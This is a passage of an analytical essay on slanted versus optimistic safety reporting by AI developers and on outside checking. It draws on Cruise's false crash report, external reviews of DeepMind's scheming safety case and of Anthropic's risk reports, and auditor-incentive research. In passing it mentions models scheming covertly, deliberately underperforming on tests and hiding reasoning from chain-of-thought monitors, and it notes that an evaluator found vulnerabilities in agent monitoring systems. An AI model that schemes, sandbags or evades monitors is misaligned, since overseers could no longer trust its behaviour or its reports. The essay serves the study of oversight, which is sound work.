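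In November, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The federal prosecutors' statement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), describes a deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine and meet other conditions for three years, or prosecutors could pursue the charge.

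Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview any regulators. But a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove what each employee intended. It is still much stronger evidence of deliberate slant than the reports alone could provide.

Investigators could establish that much because they had the company's internal records. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and Cruise later gave prosecutors some legally privileged documents and access to witnesses. Messages and meeting records showed who had heard about the dragging, and when. The missing fact was also a physical event captured on video, so employees who knew of it could hardly have disagreed honestly about whether it happened. A developer that concludes its AI system is safe enough is estimating a probability, and investigators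 would find it much harder to prove that the developer did not believe its estimate.

Even at Cruise, the person who drafted the report did not know everything the company knew. The paralegal who drafted the first report told Quinn Emanuel that he was unaware of the dragging, and the colleagues who reviewed his draft did not discuss including it. For the update, he asked whether there was any news of the incident or the pedestrian. A colleague said no, meaning only that he had no news of her condition, and the paralegal reported that there were no updates. Economic models usually treat the developer as one person with one belief, but the employee who writes a company's report can think it is accurate while many others there know it is incomplete.

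Other evidence is mixed. Interviewees gave second-hand accounts of a colleague's relief that California officials had not noticed the dragging. Yet Cruise employees said they had discussed it fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments the same day, which fits poorly with a company-wide plan to conceal it.

A single case can't show how often companies deliberately mislead regulators. It came to light because a woman was badly injured on a public street, cameras recorded it, and several agencies had the power to investigate. Cruise later amended four other crash reports, all on low-speed collisions without severe injuries. But the company reviewed its own reports, and the amendments don't show why details were missing.

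### Observations that would separate slant from optimism

The most direct evidence would be a private probability estimate that the developer's staff wrote down before anyone drafted the public conclusion. Suppose safety reports had to state a probability, and three developers all published 0.875 after an adverse signal, the figure a favourable signal would justify. Their private estimates would show how each had arrived at it.

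| Developer | Evidence supports | Private estimate | Published estimate | Optimism | Deliberate slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the result and hides it | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Misreads the result as favourable | 0.438 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Starts at 0.80, then exaggerates | 0.438 | 0.571 | 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Slant is the gap between the private and published figures, so a single document can reveal it. Optimism is harder to measure because, outside the example, nobody knows what the evidence supports. If developers privately gave such systems a figure of 0.571 and the true figure was 0.438, a study would need the outcomes of about 107 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Asking several outsiders to judge the same evidence would be faster, but they could share the developer's mistakes.

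No AI developer appears to publish estimates of this kind. Staff at these companies presumably discuss risks in messages, as Cruise's staff did, and Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI could bring some of those messages into court. But employees who expect outsiders to read their estimates may slant them too, or stop writing them down. An independent body could reduce this problem by holding the estimates confidentially and releasing only the average gap between private and published figures.

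A regulator could also compare what a developer tells different audiences. Some of the material for this exists or soon will, such as California's confidential summaries of internal risks and the unredacted documents that auditors in Illinois will see. But a fair comparison requires the same claim about the same model at the same time, and these documents were not designed for that. Anthropic's statements to the public and to investors about AI that speeds up its research differ, but they can't be fairly compared either, because they relied on different models. Statements can also differ for innocent reasons, such as the removal of details that would help an attacker.

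Finally, a developer could ask people who gain nothing from a release to assess the same evidence as people who do. If the disinterested group gave less favourable probabilities while the interested group's private and public figures matched, the likely explanation would be sincere optimism that follows self-interest. Assigning people to the groups at random would rule out the alternative explanation that optimists choose jobs that depend on releases.

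AI developers have only parts of such a comparison. Whoever writes the dissenting report in OpenAI's training reviews still works for a company that gains from the model. AISI's testers gain nothing from a release, but they may not see everything the developer sees. No developer is known to have compared randomly assigned groups.

Assessors with no stake in a conclusion could agree with those who have one and still be wrong, because they can share the developer's confidence, as the officials who signed off the Nimrod's safety case did. Some of the disinterested assessors would therefore have to come from outside the company and record their estimates before learning what its staff had concluded.

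## Does outside checking correct the reports?

Outsiders have begun to review AI developers' safety conclusions, some using only published documents and others with access to a company's records and staff. Their reviews show what outsiders can find and what developers then change. Few such reviews exist so far, so the best measurements of how checking fails, and how to fix it, come from pollution control.

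### A review with little access

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed it as outsiders and described the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

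DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It cites tests on proxy tasks as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but they could not establish exactly what it covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They could not tell whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify what new evidence would invalidate it, although DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities it says the model lacks.

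The supporting evidence had gaps too. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found that only a brief analogy supported this claim, and they offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold. The CrowdStrike failure is the better example. It cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls without stealth.

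The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Optimism could easily lead an author to go from the narrow claim to the broad one without meaning to deceive anyone.

The reviewers attribute the shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. One case can't establish that, but most developers publish less explicit arguments than DeepMind did. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, and several of the gaps would matter less in a research paper. Their review was a first response to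 a finished document, so it shows what problems outsiders can find but not whether the developer would correct them.

### What changed after METR's reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had much more access when it reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the same risk for Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that Opus 4.6 might automate scientific research.

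| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main non-public evidence | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one interview to verify them | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, results of internal monitoring |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
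| Effect of revisions on METR's objections | 23 in an earlier draft, 12 in the final review | 2 significant and 6 minor ones removed | 1 significant and 1 minor one removed in anticipation of a correction |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could check for confidential material; changed nothing | Could veto the review; METR reworded one point | Could veto the review; redacted nothing |

In the first review, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a claim about its training. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works less well if training has taught the model to hide unwelcome thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts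 of its report. This looks more like sincere error than concealment, because Anthropic found the evidence against its claim itself and shared it with METR. Anthropic wrote that it largely agreed with METR and with its own internal reviewers, though it did not endorse every concern.

The 2026 reviews exposed a weakness in how Anthropic had gathered its evidence. To show that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Five had at first answered otherwise, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic had counted that person as a "no".

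The most sceptical answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Anthropic also followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk. In the numerical example, if a developer repeats only its adverse tests and accepts the second result, the probability of safety after a favourable report falls from 0.875 to 0.83, even if each test is fair. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

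METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion. By May, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any risky field of science, and METR had its own test results. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR could therefore confirm that the conclusion was probably right, but not that the report had justified it.

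A developer that can veto publication could release only the most favourable outside reviews, as it can with its other results. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the 2026 reviews, that they were under way. If no review had appeared, readers could have suspected that the findings were unfavourable, as in the unravelling argument. METR wants future agreements to allow the developer only to redact sensitive information.

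Later in 2026, METR did a deeper review, working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 alongside an earlier model, and METR's was higher because it included data on unreleased models.

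Readers could not check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Deep access gave METR a better view of the company, but the public still had to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, but that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

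The assessment also bears on the threshold for faster research that Anthropic discussed in its conflicting statements about Mythos 5.2. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, based on her colleagues' report, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Why a checker may be biased too

Outside checkers have interests of their own. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may want to be hired again, and one who needs the developer's permission to see its records may avoid conflict with the developer. Reviewers can also have a stake in a method. For example, Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, helped create Assurance 2.0, the approach whose value the review set out to demonstrate.

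Even a reviewer with nothing to gain may be reluctant to contradict a conclusion they have already read, as the second assessor in the numerical example was. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers map the risks and weigh the evidence themselves before they read the developer's assessment.

The clearest evidence that payment can corrupt checking comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator and 473 plants. About half of the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the experiment changed three things:

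- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy.
- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Emissions from the plants they audited then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters reduced theirs.

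The improvement also appeared when Duflo and colleagues compared the work of the same auditors under both systems. These auditors evidently knew how to take accurate readings, so their false readings were mostly deliberate. The experiment is less informative about optimism. It also changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement.

AI regulators could copy the separate fund fairly easily. Randomly assigning assessors would achieve less as long as only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. Back-checks would work for test scores, which a second team can reproduce, but nobody can determine whether a system is "safe enough" by repeating a measurement.

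Paying auditors to catch unsafe behaviour can also discourage thorough auditing. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a government that funds auditors but cannot tell thorough ones from careless ones. In the model, AI companies can tell, and some develop their systems safely only if they face a thorough auditor. Thorough auditors therefore have little unsafe behaviour to catch. If the government mainly pays them for catching it, they earn too little to cover their higher costs, so auditors stop investing in better methods.

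Bova instead recommends rewarding every auditor unless evidence emerges that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. For this to work, the government must be able to discover what auditors missed, which was the purpose of the back-checks in Gujarat. When the risks are low, well-funded auditors may also slow companies down for little benefit.

### How large a penalty an audit needs

The numerical example shows what an audit has to achieve. Suppose that approval is worth 0.20 to the developer, in the same units as its reputation. After an adverse signal, honesty gives it a reputational advantage of 0.05, so a false favourable report still leaves it with a gain of 0.15. If audits catch 30% of false reports, the loss from being caught must be at least

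0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50.

This assumes that the developer keeps the benefit of approval even when an auditor catches it. If the audit happens before the verdict and prevents approval, the developer also loses the 0.20, so a smaller penalty is enough.

| False reports that the audit catches | Loss needed if the audit follows approval | Loss needed if the audit prevents approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 1.30 |
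| 30% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0 |

At a 30% detection rate, bad publicity alone could not impose the loss of 0.50 needed to deter false reports. A developer that sends a false favourable report can expect a reputation for competence of 0.375, so it could lose at most that much on average. If the audit came after approval and bad publicity were the only sanction, the audit would have to catch at least 40% of false reports. An auditor that wanted repeat business might keep quiet about half of what it found. The 30% detection rate would then fall to 15%, and the necessary loss would double to 1.00.

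An audit can also correct sincere mistakes. When developers in the numerical example misread 40% of their adverse signals, favourable reports became too weak for approval. Suppose that an auditor catches 30% of these mistakes, whether or not the system is in fact safe, and has the reports changed to adverse. Of 160 mistaken favourable reports, 112 remain, of which 49 concern safe systems. A favourable report now implies

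P(safe | favourable report) = (525 + 49) / (600 + 112) = 574 / 712 = 0.81.

The regulator can approve systems again, but its loss falls only from 700 to 678. The loss is 475 when developers read all their results correctly.

### Three ways to organise the checking

Regulators and companies could place evaluators inside a developer, hire independent auditors, or ask a second team to argue that the system is unsafe. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each option handles the three main ways a report can mislead.

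| Design | Deliberate slant | Optimism | Selective testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Good, if they can compare the report with internal records | Fair, but they may come to share the staff's confidence | Good, because they can find tests the report leaves out |
| Independent audits | Good, if the developer does not choose or pay the auditor and false reports bring a penalty | Fair, if auditors judge the evidence for themselves | Poor, unless auditors can see test logs or order new tests |
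| Opposing team | Fair, if the regulator sees its argument | Good, because someone has a reason to look for errors | Fair, if it has access to the system and the test records |

**Embedded evaluators** have access to systems, staff and documents much as employees do, and usually work from the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

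The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement. These evaluators are best placed to uncover selective testing because they can see how many tests the developer ran. In the numerical example, when the regulator saw all three tests instead of only the best one, its loss fell from 705 to 297.

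How much the public learns depends on the terms of publication. Charnock and colleagues list four options: no information, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A bare statement is the most open to abuse, because the developer could cite it as a sign of openness even if the evaluators were alarmed. A summary gives the main findings, but readers cannot judge whether the evidence supports them.

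Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body. If the developer and evaluators agreed on these terms before the work began, the developer could not wait to see the results before deciding how much to publish.

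**Independent audits** can cover a whole company and judge it against a common standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor relies on what the company provides. They consider the first level the peak of current practice and the second, which gives auditors more access to non-public information, a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Current audits can therefore make it riskier for a company to slant its reports, but they cannot rule out that it has done so.

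To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment supports that priority. Even under the Illinois audit law, developers will hire their own auditors.

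**An opposing team** starts by assuming that the developer's conclusion is wrong. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did this in three counter-cases. They argued that DeepMind was wrong to rely on behavioural tests to show that a dangerous ability was absent, on human oversight that it had not described in practical terms, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation running it. Someone who already believed the conclusion might not think to question these assumptions.

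Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave an economic reason for such a division of labour in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose one investigator must search for evidence both for and against safety, and the regulator can base pay only on its final decision. An investigator who has found strong evidence of safety has little reason to keep looking, because evidence of danger would cancel it out and return the regulator to its default, as if the investigator had found nothing. Paying for the default wouldn't help, because an investigator could then be paid without doing any work. If the regulator instead hires two investigators, and rewards one when the case for safety prevails and the other when the case against it prevails, each has a reason to search.

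Advocates hide evidence that hurts their own side. Their opponents have a reason to look for that evidence but may not be able to find it, especially if the developer controls it. An opposing team therefore needs the same access as the people who wrote the safety case, and its members need protection if the developer employs them. The regulator should also expect the opposing team to exaggerate, and discount its warnings accordingly.

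### When both experts want approval

Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) showed in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* that a regulator can get honest reports from two biased experts by comparing what they report, though this does not necessarily benefit the regulator. In their model, two experts with the same interests openly choose tests, see the results privately and report separately to a decision-maker. Neither can commit to honesty. If both choose the same test, they see the same result, so contradictory reports reveal that one of them has lied. The decision-maker cannot tell which, but she can respond in a way that leaves neither better off than if both had told the truth.

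In one example, the initial probability of a state is 0.45, and the experts' favourite test moves it to either 0.30 or 0.60. A single expert would want to misreport either result. With two experts, if their reports contradict each other, the decision-maker acts as if the probability were 0.40. Whichever result the experts saw, they like that action less than the outcome of reporting honestly. Each expert therefore reports honestly and does as well as a single expert who could choose a test and commit to revealing its result.

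Suppose an auditor who also wants approval checks the developer in the numerical example. Both see the result of the most persuasive test described earlier, and the regulator approves a system only if both report a pass. Neither can gain by lying about a failure, because the other's honest report would still lead to refusal. Both therefore report truthfully, so cross-checking removes the slant. But the regulator's loss is still 700, the same as with no evidence, because the developer keeps the advantage of choosing the test.

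The regulator can do better if it also decides which tests count. Atakan and colleagues proved that the decision-maker can benefit in another equilibrium if the experts' favourite test would be informative from at least one starting belief. In the numerical example, if a perfect test were available and the regulator ignored reports based on anything weaker, the experts would choose the perfect test because they prefer 700 approvals to none. The regulator's loss would then fall to zero.

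This works only if the two experts do not coordinate their reports. If the developer and the auditor agreed in advance to always report a pass, the regulator would never see a contradiction. Their reports would also agree, even without coordination, if both were optimists who misread a failure in the same way.
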